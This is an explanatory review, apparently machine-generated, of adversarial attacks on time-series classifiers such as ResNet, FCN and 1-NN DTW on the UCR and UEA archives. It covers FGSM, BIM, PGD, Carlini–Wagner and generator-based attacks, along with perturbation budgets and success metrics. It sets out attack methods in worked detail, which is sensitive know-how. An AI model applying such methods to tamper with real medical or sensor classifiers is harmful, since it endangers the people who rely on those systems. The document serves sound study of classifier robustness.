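# Adversarial attacks on time-series classifiers: what the benchmark studies found

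## Time-series classifiers and how an attack on one is measured

A time series is an ordered sequence of measurements, and a time-series classifier is a program that assigns such a sequence to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier can label electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. RDocumentation's *ecg200* page describes a small, widely used dataset of 200 recordings, each covering a single heartbeat with 96 measurements. Of the 200 recordings, 133 show a normal heartbeat and 67 show a myocardial infarction (a heart attack). The classifier takes the 96 measurements as input and outputs one of the two labels. Researchers train it on 100 of the labeled recordings and measure its accuracy, the share of labels it gets right, on the other 100. Labeling every recording normal would be right for about two thirds of the full set, so an accuracy of 70% on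 such data is poor.

Neural networks do well at this task, but they are vulnerable to a kind of tampering that Szegedy and colleagues first described for image classifiers in 2014. An attacker who can work out how the network's output responds to each input value can shift many values slightly, each in the direction that moves the output away from the correct label, until the label changes. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, may leave the trace looking much as it did before. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Hassan Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to time series and illustrated it with a heartbeat trace.

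*Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023), a large comparison of classifiers, treats any ordered sequence of real numbers as a time series, even if it wasn't recorded over time, such as the outline of an object in a photograph converted to a sequence. A univariate series has one value at each step, while a multivariate series has several, one per channel, such as the three axes of a motion sensor.

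### The classifiers

The traditional benchmark is one-nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping (1-NN DTW). It compares a new series with every training series and assigns it the label of the closest one. Euclidean distance compares values at the same step, so a heartbeat whose spike comes three steps late would seem far from an otherwise identical one. Dynamic time warping can match the value at step *i* in one series with the value at step *j* in the other, provided the two steps lie within a set window of each other. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, advise that most problems need a window no wider than 20% of the series length. 1-NN DTW has no network weights, so an attacker has no network gradient to follow.

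Most of the neural classifiers use convolution, which slides a short filter along the series, multiplying and adding at each step. For example, when the filter (−1, 0, 1) is applied to the series 1, 5, 7, 4, 3, the first three values give −1 + 0 + 7 = 6. The next two steps give −5 + 0 + 4 = −1 and −7 + 0 + 3 = −4. This filter gives positive numbers where the series rises and negative ones where it falls. A convolutional network learns its filter values from the training data and stacks layers so that later filters work on the output of earlier ones.

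The fully convolutional network (FCN) has three convolutional layers, with 128, 256 and 128 filters of lengths 8, 5 and 3. It averages each final filter's output over the whole series and passes the averages to a last layer that computes a probability for each class. ResNet, the residual network, is deeper, with nine convolutional layers in three blocks. A shortcut adds each block's input to its output, which lets the gradient, the signal by which a network learns, reach the early layers without fading. *InceptionTime* (2019) describes the classifier of the same name, an ensemble of five networks that each apply filters of several lengths to the same input side by side.

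ROCKET uses 10,000 random filters instead of learned ones and computes two features from each filter's output, the maximum and the proportion of positive values. A linear classifier then uses the resulting 20,000 features to predict the class. The proportion depends only on how many values are positive, which a tiny change to the input usually doesn't alter, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack on ROCKET can therefore use only the maxima, unless the attacker replaces the proportion with a smoother function.

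*Look Into the LITE in Deep Learning for Time Series Classification* (Ali Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues, 2024) compared these models on 128 datasets. It also introduced LITE, a network with only 9,814 parameters, and LITETime, an ensemble of five LITE networks. The paper's parameter counts leave out the last layer, whose size depends on the number of classes.

| Classifier | Trainable parameters | Mean accuracy, 128 datasets |
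|---|---|---|
| FCN | 264,704 | 78.8% |
| ResNet | 504,000 | 80.7% |
| InceptionTime | about 2.1 million (5 × 420,192) | 84.9% |
| ROCKET | none in its 10,000 filters | 84.8% |
| LITETime | about 49,000 (5 × 9,814) | 84.6% |

These models are tiny by the standards of current AI, and extra size adds little accuracy. LITETime comes within 0.3 points of an ensemble more than forty times larger. FCN and ResNet, early targets of attack research, have the lowest accuracies in the table. Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall found that two methods performed significantly better than all others, and neither is an ordinary neural network. One is a descendant of ROCKET, and the other is HIVE-COTE 2.0, which combines the votes of four quite different kinds of classifier.

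Recurrent networks, of which the LSTM is the best known, process a series one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. Few researchers use them to classify time series. The review *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018) gives three reasons: their design suits predicting a value at every step better than assigning one label to the whole series, their gradients tend to vanish over long series, and they are hard to train and to run in parallel. Some attack studies still target them.

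Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, use attention, which computes how much weight each position in the series should give every other position. ConvTran, a prominent example, applies convolutional layers before attention. In *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*, Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) counted 54 new algorithms for multivariate classification in the 2025 papers they surveyed. Sixteen were transformers, twelve were foundation models or similar general-purpose networks, and seven were convolutional. Attack research limited to FCN and ResNet therefore covers a shrinking share of the classifiers people now build.

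### The UCR and UEA archives

Nearly all of this work uses the UCR archive, a public collection that Eamonn Keogh's group at the University of California, Riverside, released in 2002 with 16 univariate datasets. It grew to 85 datasets in 2015 and 128 in 2018. The series come from image outlines, sensors, motion capture, spectrographs, electrocardiograms and household electrical devices, and some are simulated. One well-known dataset, GunPoint, tracks the hand of an actor who either draws and aims a replica gun or points a finger.

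Many of the datasets are very small. *Deep learning for time series classification* reports that series lengths in the 85-dataset edition range from 24 to 2,709 values, and training sets from 16 to 8,926 series. Twenty datasets have 50 training series or fewer. Test sets can be just as small. *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) lists 20 training and 20 test series for BeetleFly, and 23 training and 861 test series for ECGFiveDays. On BeetleFly, one changed prediction moves the accuracy by five percentage points. A study that averages its results over the archive gives BeetleFly's 20 test series as much total weight as ECGFiveDays's 861.

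Dau and colleagues also acknowledge that the archive's data reflects its founders' hobbies and whatever was easy to collect, which explains the many image outlines. They list the criticism that the patterns are already aligned and cut to equal length, and that every series belongs to exactly one known class. The Cricket datasets, for example, have no class for "no signal", although an umpire makes no signal for perhaps 99% of a match. These simplifications help in comparing algorithms, but they limit what the archive can show about real attacks, because an outline taken from a photograph has no sensor feed to tamper with, and a live system has to find the heartbeat or gesture before it can classify it.

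The multivariate counterpart is the UEA archive, named after the University of East Anglia. Bagnall, Dau and colleagues (2018), in *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018*, assembled 30 datasets, mostly of human activity and other movement, brain signals, heart signals and sound. These datasets vary more in size than the univariate ones. Series lengths run from 8 steps in PenDigits to 17,984 in EigenWorms, which records the movements of roundworms, and the number of channels runs from 2 to 1,345. StandWalkJump has 12 training series and 15 test series. Despite its name, the Epilepsy dataset contains only healthy participants, who wore a motion sensor on the wrist while they walked, ran, sawed wood or mimicked a seizure. In 2026 Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 133 problems and renamed it Multiverse. More than three quarters of those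 problems involve motion or biological signals.

Z-normalisation, a preparation step that matters a great deal for attacks, subtracts a series' mean from every value and divides the results by the series' standard deviation. The series 1, 5, 7, 4, 3 has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, so it becomes −1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0, −0.5. This keeps the shape of the series but removes its absolute level and scale. Dau and colleagues defend the practice using the GunPoint dataset. If the camera zooms in, or an actor comes to the next session in high heels, the raw height of the hand changes but the z-normalised series does not.

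*On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) notes that the first 85 UCR datasets were z-normalised when released, but that some of the 43 added later have not been normalised. An attack study on all 128 datasets must therefore normalise those itself, or its perturbations will have no common scale.

### Perturbations and budgets

Write *x* for the original series, *f(x)* for the label the classifier gives it and δ for the change the attacker adds. In the definition that Hassan Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use, the altered series is an adversarial example when two conditions hold:

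f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The first condition requires the classifier's label to change. The second caps the size of the change to the input at ε, the perturbation budget. The cap replaces a case-by-case check that the altered heartbeat is still normal. Without a cap, the attacker could replace the heartbeat with a recording of an infarction, and the classifier would be right to change its label.

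The subscript *p* determines how size is measured, and three choices are common. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

Suppose one attacker alters the z-normalised series above by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1). All five values change, so L0 is 5. L2 is √0.05, or about 0.22, and L∞ is 0.1. A second attacker lowers only the peak, by 0.2, so L0 is 1 and both L2 and L∞ are 0.2. The second change is smaller by L0 and L2 but twice as large by L∞. An L∞ budget of 0.1 therefore allows only the first attack, while an L2 budget of 0.2 allows only the second.

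Attack studies on time series mostly use L∞, often with ε = 0.1. On z-normalised data, this lets each value move by at most a tenth of the series' standard deviation. The example series has a standard deviation of 2, so each raw value may move by up to 0.2, and 1, 5, 7, 4, 3 could become 1.2, 4.8, 7.2, 4.2, 2.8. A shift of that size is hard to see on a steep spike but may show as jitter on the flat stretch between two spikes.

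Hassan Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set the limit of 0.1 heuristically, following work on images. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026), which studies attacks generated by a second neural network, allowed three to four times as much, between 0.3 and 0.4, on three normalised UCR datasets. The two studies' success rates are therefore hard to compare.

Unlike L∞, the L2 norm grows with the length of the series when every value moves by the same amount. If every value moves by 0.1, the L2 norm is 0.1 × √T for a series of T steps, which is about 1 for a heartbeat of 96 values and about 5.2 for the longest series in the 85-dataset archive. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) reports the average L2 distance between original and altered series as a measure of subtlety, but this average can be large either because the attack was crude or because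 the series were long.

Z-normalisation can also undo part of an attack. If the L∞ budget is 0.1, adding 0.1 to every value uses all of it, but a system that normalises its input again will subtract the shift along with the mean. Papers therefore need to state whether the attacker adds the perturbation before or after normalisation.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, such as "normal" for a patient who is ill. If there are only two classes and the classifier is initially correct, the two goals are the same because there is only one wrong label. This matters for 31 of the 85 older UCR datasets, which have two classes. The targeted task is far harder on the ShapesAll dataset, which has 60. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) counts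 a targeted attack as successful only if the new label is the chosen one and differs from the label before the attack, so that errors the classifier was already making don't count as successes.

The attacker's knowledge of the classifier matters even more. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to push each value. The well-known attack algorithms differ mainly in how many steps they take along the gradient. In the black-box setting, the attacker does not have the parameters, and the method depends on which outputs the attacker can see. An attacker who sees scores, such as "normal, 83%", can estimate the gradient by making many small changes to the input and observing how the score changes. An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from a small change until the label flips. A common workaround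 is to start from a series that the classifier already gets wrong and move it step by step towards the original while keeping the wrong label.

An attacker who cannot query the target can train another classifier, attack that one and hope the perturbation transfers to the target. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) used a related method that needs the target's outputs but not its gradients. They trained a neural network to imitate 1-NN DTW and used the imitation to attack the original.

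Baronov and colleagues' basic generator needs access to the target classifier during training, although they describe their problem as black-box, meaning that the attacker has no access to the model or its weights. Each training step computes gradients through the classifier, and only the finished generator works without them. The generator therefore saves computing time for an attacker who once had full access, but training it is impossible without that access. Their transfer tests, which target a different architecture, come closer to the black-box setting.

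All of these attackers change only the input, not the trained classifier itself. A different kind of attack plants triggers in the training data, so that the trained classifier misclassifies inputs that contain a certain pattern.

### Three measures of one attack

Accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original test series minus the accuracy on the altered ones. Attack success rate is the share of attacked series whose label the attack changes, though studies differ in which series they count. Robust accuracy is the share of all test series that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack the budget allows on each one.

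An invented example shows how much they can differ. A classifier labels 100 heartbeats as normal or abnormal and gets 80 right. An attacker then perturbs all 100.

| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Wrong before the attack | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 38%, a drop of 42 points. The attack success rate is 60%, or 48 of the 80 heartbeats that the classifier had right. Robust accuracy is 32%.

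An attack can easily turn a wrong prediction into a right one, as it did for the six heartbeats. Hassan Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, for example, did not use the true test labels and pushed each series away from whatever class the classifier had predicted. If the prediction was wrong, the push can correct it. Those six heartbeats raise the accuracy after the attack to 38%, but they do not count towards robust accuracy, because a perturbation of zero is always within the budget and the classifier gets them wrong when they are unchanged.

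Papers also define the success rate differently. Baronov and colleagues report a "fooling rate", the share of all inputs whose prediction changed, which here is (48 + 6) out of 100, or 54%. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* divides the number of misclassified altered series by the number of all altered series. Read literally, that gives 62%, which includes 14 errors the classifier already made before the attack. The same attack on the same classifier therefore has a success rate of 54%, 60% or 62%, depending on which paper's definition is used.

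Accuracy drop has a different fault because it omits the starting accuracy. A fall from 95% to 53% and a fall from 50% to 8% are both drops of 42 points, but the first classifier still labels about half of its inputs correctly and the second fewer than one in ten. A weak classifier can also look robust only because it has less accuracy to lose. Robust accuracy avoids both problems because it measures the accuracy that remains under attack.

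Chance also makes success rates uncertain on test sets this small. A 60% success rate measured on 80 heartbeats has a margin of error of roughly eleven percentage points either way, and the margin is wider on the archive's smallest sets.

Robust accuracy is defined as accuracy under the worst perturbations the budget allows, but no one can try every possible perturbation of 96 values. Researchers therefore report accuracy under the attacks they ran. In the example, 32% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better attack within the same budget could lower it.

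## The first archive-wide test: one residual network on 85 datasets

In *Adversarial sample crafting for time series classification with elastic similarity measures* (2018), Oregi, Del Ser and colleagues attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier on one synthetic dataset by following the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier. A year later, Hassan Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran two attacks on a neural network, ResNet, across all 85 datasets then in the UCR archive. They also published their code, the trained networks and the perturbed series.

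Much of the later work copies part of this set-up. *SWAP* (2023) and *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* extended the testing to the 128 datasets in the archive's 2018 edition. In 2026, Baronov and colleagues still describe the same family of gradient attacks as the standard baselines.

### The attacks, step by step

Both attacks come from research on images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the whole perturbation in one step:

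δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, ŷ))

Here x is the series, ŷ is the label the network gives it, and J is the loss, which grows as the network's probability for ŷ falls. The attacker runs the series through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to get one derivative per time step. A positive derivative means raising the value at that step raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every value by the full budget ε in that direction.

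For example, a z-normalised series might have the values −1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0 and −0.5, and the derivatives of the loss with respect to them might be 0.3, −0.02, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2. With ε = 0.1, FGSM adds 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, which gives −1.4, 0.4, 1.6, 0.1 and −0.6. The second value moves as far as the fourth, although the loss is twenty times less sensitive to it. An L∞ budget limits only the largest change to any single value, so moving the second value by 0.1 doesn't reduce how far the attacker can move the others.

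If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, no perturbation within the budget does more damage than this one. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated it on logistic regression, a model of that kind, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

In a deep network the derivatives change as the input moves, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size α and recomputed the gradient after each one. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

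x′₀ = x

x′ₙ₊₁ = clip( x′ₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x′ₙ, ŷ)) )

The clip operation keeps every value within ε of where it began by computing min{x + ε, max{x − ε, x′}}. Suppose α is 0.02, ε is 0.1 and a value starts at 1.5 with a positive derivative. The first three steps raise it to 1.52, 1.54 and 1.56. If the derivative then turns negative, the value comes back down, but if it stays positive, the value reaches 1.6 and clipping holds it there. FGSM would have moved the value straight to 1.6 in both cases. BIM computes a gradient at every step, while FGSM computes only one in total.

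Projected gradient descent (PGD), the third standard attack, is nearly the same procedure as BIM. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) explains that BIM starts at the original series, while PGD starts at a random point within the budget and can restart from several such points. This helps when following the gradient from the original series doesn't produce a successful attack.

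None of these attacks uses the order of the values, so they can move neighbouring values in opposite directions and leave a jagged trace. Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues later investigated smoother perturbations in *Time series adversarial attacks* (2023).

### What happened to ResNet

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained one ResNet per dataset on the archive's training split, for 1,500 passes through the data, and perturbed only the series in the test split. The budget was 0.1 throughout. They left BIM's step size and number of steps at the defaults of CleverHans, a software library of attacks, and did not report either value. Both values matter because BIM cannot reach the edge of the budget if its steps are too few and too small.

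Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. These figures are percentage points, as the results table published with their code shows. On FordA, accuracy under FGSM falls from 91.8% to 33.9%, which the paper calls a decrease of 57.9%. As a share of the original accuracy, the decrease would be 63%.

In the table, ResNet's accuracy averages 83.2% over the 85 datasets before the attack, 40.0% after FGSM and 27.3% after BIM. The FGSM drop matches the paper's figure, but the BIM drop is 55.9 points, about one less than the paper states. ResNet lost roughly half its original accuracy to FGSM and two thirds to BIM.

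| Dataset | ResNet, original | ResNet, FGSM | ResNet, BIM | FCN, original | FCN, FGSM | FCN, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 85 datasets | 83.2% | 40.0% | 27.3% | 81.4% | 43.2% | 38.5% |
| FordA | 91.8% | 33.9% | 21.6% | 90.1% | 59.6% | 57.3% |
| Ham | 80.0% | 21.0% | 20.0% | 71.4% | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| Coffee | 100.0% | 50.0% | 35.7% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| Beef | 76.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
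| SmallKitchenAppliances | 78.9% | 40.5% | 21.9% | 78.7% | 47.5% | 28.8% |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 95.9% | 92.5% | 91.6% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| CBF | 98.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% | 99.4% | 95.3% | 94.7% |
| synthetic_control | 100.0% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Two_Patterns | 100.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 82.6% |

The FCN columns show what happened when the researchers gave the series perturbed against ResNet to the other network.

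BIM's advantage over FGSM was consistent across datasets (p ≤ 10⁻¹⁵ on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two attacks dataset by dataset), and it was much larger on some than on others. On wafer, ResNet was still 86.6% accurate after FGSM but only 7.3% accurate after BIM. Testing that network only with FGSM, which needs less computation, would have made it look robust.

FordA contains recordings of engine noise, 500 values each, and the task is to detect whether a certain fault is present. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also varied the budget on this dataset. BIM brought accuracy down to almost zero as the budget grew, while FGSM stopped working at the larger budgets. They attribute this to FGSM changing every point by the full budget, including points where the change does not help. Kurakin and colleagues had found something similar on images. FGSM's damage levelled off over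 a wide range of budgets, while the iterative methods made finer changes that fooled the classifier more often.

The accuracies after the attack make ResNet look more robust than it was. On Ham, a two-class dataset of spectra from Spanish and French dry-cured hams, BIM lowered accuracy from 80% to exactly 20%. Reversing every prediction would give the same result, because the 20% of series that ResNet had misclassified would then be classified correctly. Robust accuracy would be zero in that case. Accuracy also fell to exactly 100% minus its original value on six other two-class datasets, including yoga (87.2% to 12.8%) and Herring (64.1% to 35.9%). Herring's 28-point drop is one of the smaller ones in the table, but the attack may well have succeeded on every series.

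Ismail Fawaz and colleagues name DiatomSizeReduction as the one dataset where the attacks failed to reduce accuracy. Under FGSM, accuracy rose from 30.1% to 46.7%. The network had overfitted the tiny training set and misclassified most test examples, so the attack corrected some of its errors. When Tariq and colleagues later trained a ResNet that reached 97% on this dataset, FGSM cut its accuracy to 10% and BIM to 4%.

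Several of the datasets were presented with a motive for an attack, such as passing off cheap Robusta coffee as Arabica, selling beef mixed with offal as pure, or hiding which appliances a household uses. However, the attacks were untargeted, so any change from the correct class to another counted as a success. This makes no difference for Coffee, which has only two classes. But Beef includes several kinds of adulteration, and a sample that moves from "liver" to "kidney" counts as a success although it would still fail the inspection. The drop of 66.7 points on Beef therefore doesn't measure how often adulterated meat would pass as pure.

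ResNet averages the outputs of its last 128 filters over time and classifies each series from those 128 numbers alone. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also plotted the original and perturbed series on a two-dimensional map, based on the distances between them in this 128-dimensional space. The perturbed ham samples had moved towards the opposite class, and the perturbed coffee samples had moved to the border between the two classes. A change of at most 0.1 per time step was therefore enough to move a series substantially in this space, though the map can't show the distances exactly.

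### Short series and simulated series

Under BIM, accuracy fell by only 3.3 points on Two_Patterns, 4.3 on ItalyPowerDemand and 6.0 on synthetic_control. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that three of the archive's six simulated datasets were among the six hardest to attack, and that ItalyPowerDemand, the second hardest, has the shortest series, with 24 values each. They suggested that short series give the attacker less to change.

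An idealised linear classifier shows why that could be so. Suppose the score for a class is a weighted sum of the values, each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the label changes once the score has fallen by more than 0.3. The attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every value with a negative one. Each time step then takes 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 off the score, and the steps add up:

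shift in score = ε × average size of a weight × number of time steps

The score shifts by 0.5 over 100 steps, which changes the label, but by only 0.12 over 24 steps, which does not. Changing the label of the shorter series would require a budget of just over 0.25. Random changes of ±0.1 mostly cancel out, so they would typically shift the score by only about 0.05 over 100 steps.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain why images, with their many pixels, are so easy to attack. Although it leaves out a lot, the argument fits ItalyPowerDemand, where the attacks needed a budget of at least 0.3 to fool the network on the series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted.

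One omission is that weights usually get smaller as inputs get longer. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out that networks are usually initialised with weights proportional to one over the square root of the number of inputs. If weights of 0.05 are typical for 100 steps, weights of about 0.10 are typical for 24, and the shift over 24 steps is 0.24 instead of 0.12. Vulnerability then grows with the square root of the length. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues confirmed this growth on trained image networks by enlarging the same pictures from 32 to 256 pixels a side.

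ResNet's averaging over time weakens the argument further. If a network slides one filter along the series and averages the outputs, a longer series gives the attacker more values to perturb, but each value counts for proportionally less in the average. The largest possible shift in the average is therefore the same at any length, apart from effects at the two ends. ResNet has many more layers, but it ends with the same average. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that average pooling dampens gradients, and their theorems do not cover residual networks.

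Real networks are not linear either, even over small distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many regions in which the network behaves differently, contrary to Goodfellow's assumption. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still found that the linear approximation predicted most of the damage from the very small perturbations they used. The two results are compatible because a function can bend many times and keep roughly the same overall slope.

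The companion results suggest that series length is not the whole explanation. The four datasets with the shortest series, from 24 to 70 values, all kept more than 80% accuracy under BIM. But accuracy fell from 74.8% to 12.5% on DistalPhalanxTW, with 80 values per series, and from 100% to 0.4% on TwoLeadECG, with 82. Two_Patterns has longer series than either, at 128 values, and was the hardest to attack of all the datasets. A proper test would stretch or shorten the series in a single dataset, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did with images, because different datasets also differ in other ways, above all in how far apart their classes are.

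The suggestion about simulated data has even less support. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues supposed that these datasets resist attack because people design them around visible differences, which small perturbations cannot erase. That may be true of synthetic_control, whose classes include rising and falling trends. But the other three simulated datasets were not hard to attack. Under BIM, accuracy fell to 11.8% on ChlorineConcentration, 4.6% on MALLAT and 36.1% on ShapeletSim.

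### Passing the perturbed series to another network

To test whether an attacker needs the target's parameters, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran an FCN on the series they had perturbed against ResNet. The FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2 points with FGSM and 42.8 with BIM. FGSM kept almost nine tenths of the effect it had on ResNet, but BIM kept only about three quarters. This is probably because BIM fits its perturbation more closely to ResNet's own gradients, and part of that fit is useless against another network. On the wafer dataset, FGSM did more damage than BIM, cutting the FCN's accuracy to 64.3% compared with 81.2%.

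The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. On OSULeaf, which contains leaf outlines, BIM reduced ResNet's accuracy to 0%, and the same perturbed series reduced FCN's to 6.6%. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, ResNet fell from 93.5% to 36.4% but FCN fell only from 93.9% to 88.0%, so an attacker without access to the target network would have had little success on that dataset.

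This was also about the easiest kind of transfer, because both networks learned from the same training series, use filters of the same three lengths, and average over time before the last layer. The test shows that the perturbations are not specific to one set of weights, but it does not cover an attacker who has to collect other data and guess the kind of model, or a very different target such as ROCKET.

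The HandOutlines results also leave it unclear whether the direction of the perturbation mattered. Accuracy was 36.2% with either attack on either network, which would happen if both networks gave every perturbed outline the same label. The original outlines are smooth, and any jagged noise might cause errors in a network trained only on smooth ones. The study did not include a control with random changes of ±0.1, which would have separated that effect from the effect of the chosen direction.

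### What kind of attacker this was

Using one budget for all 85 datasets makes the results easy to compare but hard to interpret, because a change of a tenth of a standard deviation may be invisible in engine noise but obvious on a smooth spectrum. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022) raises the more basic objection that limiting the size of the changes may not guarantee that the series still belongs to its original class. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues show how accuracy varies with the budget for only two datasets, FordA and ItalyPowerDemand, and they did not have a person or instrument check the altered series.

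Training only one ResNet per dataset is also a problem, because chance in training can change the outcome. On Coffee, the ResNet in the original study still had 50% accuracy under FGSM, while the one that Tariq and colleagues trained fell from 100% before the attack to 0% after it.

The researchers carried out their attacks by changing numbers in stored files. These attacks need the complete series, because the gradient at the first time step depends on later values. Someone interfering with a live engine sensor would have to choose the first change before knowing the rest of the recording. For someone who can edit the file afterwards, it would be much simpler to replace the Robusta spectrum with a genuine Arabica one. The small perturbation is worth the trouble only if somebody is likely to compare the file with the original or notice a duplicate.

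The diesel emissions scandal only slightly resembles this kind of attack, though Ismail Fawaz and colleagues mention it as a real case. The carmakers' software changed how the engine ran during a test and did not make a classifier misread a trace. Kurakin and colleagues had tested image attacks physically by printing perturbed pictures and photographing them with a phone, and the classifier still got a large fraction wrong. The 2019 study did no equivalent test, which would have meant playing altered engine noise to a microphone.

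### Reruns on the archive

Two later studies repeated the basic experiment, and both found large losses at the same budget. Tariq and colleagues mainly studied anomaly detectors for satellites and servers, but they also attacked an FCN, a ResNet and a multilayer perceptron (a simple network without convolution) on 71 of the UCR datasets. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, attacked undefended networks as a baseline for testing defences, including adversarial training. Han tested InceptionTime on all 128 datasets and ResNet18, another residual network, on two datasets from each of the archive's categories.

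| Study | Network and datasets | Original | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | ResNet, 85 | 83.2% | 40.0% | 27.3% | not tested |
| Tariq and colleagues | ResNet, 71 | 82.2% | 35.7% | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Han | InceptionTime, 128 | 82.3% | 48.6% | 45.3% | 43.7% |
| Han | ResNet18, subset | 80.7% | 50.0% | 49.2% | 49.5% |

The ResNet results of Tariq and colleagues are close to the original ones, which is good evidence that the averages did not depend on one particular set of trained networks. But their PGD and BIM results are identical on every dataset and every network. A working random start would normally produce at least small differences, so PGD's random start may have been inactive. Han did use a random start, but only within ±0.001, a hundredth of the budget. Neither study therefore tests well what PGD adds to BIM.

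In the rerun, ItalyPowerDemand, CBF and synthetic_control again resisted attack, and ResNet kept 86%, 87% and 95% accuracy on them under BIM. Two_Patterns had also resisted in 2019, but this time BIM cut accuracy on it to 42% for ResNet, 15% for FCN and 31% for the perceptron. Its earlier resistance therefore came from the one network trained then, not from the data.

Tariq and colleagues then tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation that changes the predicted label and has a small L2 norm, but sets no fixed limit on the change at each time step. ResNet's mean accuracy fell to 13.5%. Its accuracy fell to 7% on ItalyPowerDemand, 1% on CBF and 20% on synthetic_control. The networks therefore had adversarial examples on these datasets that FGSM and BIM could not reach at ε = 0.1. These accuracies don't measure how conspicuous the perturbations were, and a few values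 may have moved by much more than 0.1.

Han reports smaller losses, at 37 points for BIM against InceptionTime. This may be partly because InceptionTime is an ensemble. The datasets may also have contributed. The archive supplies some of the newer ones in raw units, where a limit of ±0.1 can be negligible or overwhelming, and Han does not mention normalising them when describing the experiment.

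## Forty-two sensor and medical datasets attacked by a trained generator

BIM must compute a new gradient through the classifier at each step, for every series it attacks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi did most of the computation in advance by training a second neural network, a generator, that takes a series and outputs a perturbed version of it. The trained generator perturbs a new series in one pass. The preprint dates from 2019, and a journal version followed in 2020.

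Karim and colleagues attacked FCN and 1-NN DTW on 42 datasets. 1-NN DTW has no gradient to follow, so they trained a neural network to imitate it, whereas Oregi and colleagues had smoothed the classifier.

### What the generator learns

Training the generator means lowering a loss with two parts:

L = β · (distance from x̂ to x) + (distance from f(x̂) to r(f(x)))

Here x is the original series, x̂ is the generator's output, and f gives the classifier's probability for each class. The function r alters those probabilities so that a chosen target class has the highest probability. The first distance keeps the perturbed series close to the original, since the generator could otherwise output the same infarction recording for every heartbeat. The second pulls the classifier's output towards the target class. Without it, the generator would learn to copy its input.

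The number β sets the balance, and a smaller β penalizes large changes less. But no value of β sets a maximum size for the change, so this attack has no perturbation budget like the ε of FGSM and BIM.

The function r, called reranking, raises the target class to 1.5 times the highest probability, leaves the others unchanged, and then rescales them all to sum to 1. For example, if a classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is the second class, reranking raises 0.3 to 0.9 and rescaling gives about 0.38, 0.56 and 0.06. The obvious alternative is to aim for 0, 1 and 0. Reranking may require a smaller change to the series, because the target class only has to rank first and the other classes keep their original order.

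If the classifier already assigns a series to the target class, reranking leaves that class on top, so training does not push the generator to change the label. The number of successes therefore depends on which target class the attacker chooses.

The generator also receives a second input of the same length as the series, containing the derivative of the target class's probability with respect to the value at each time step. (The preprint prints this upside down, as ∂x/∂fₜ.) FGSM uses similar information but keeps only the signs, while the generator can also learn to use the sizes. But the attacker needs a fresh gradient for every new series, either from the classifier or from an imitation of it.

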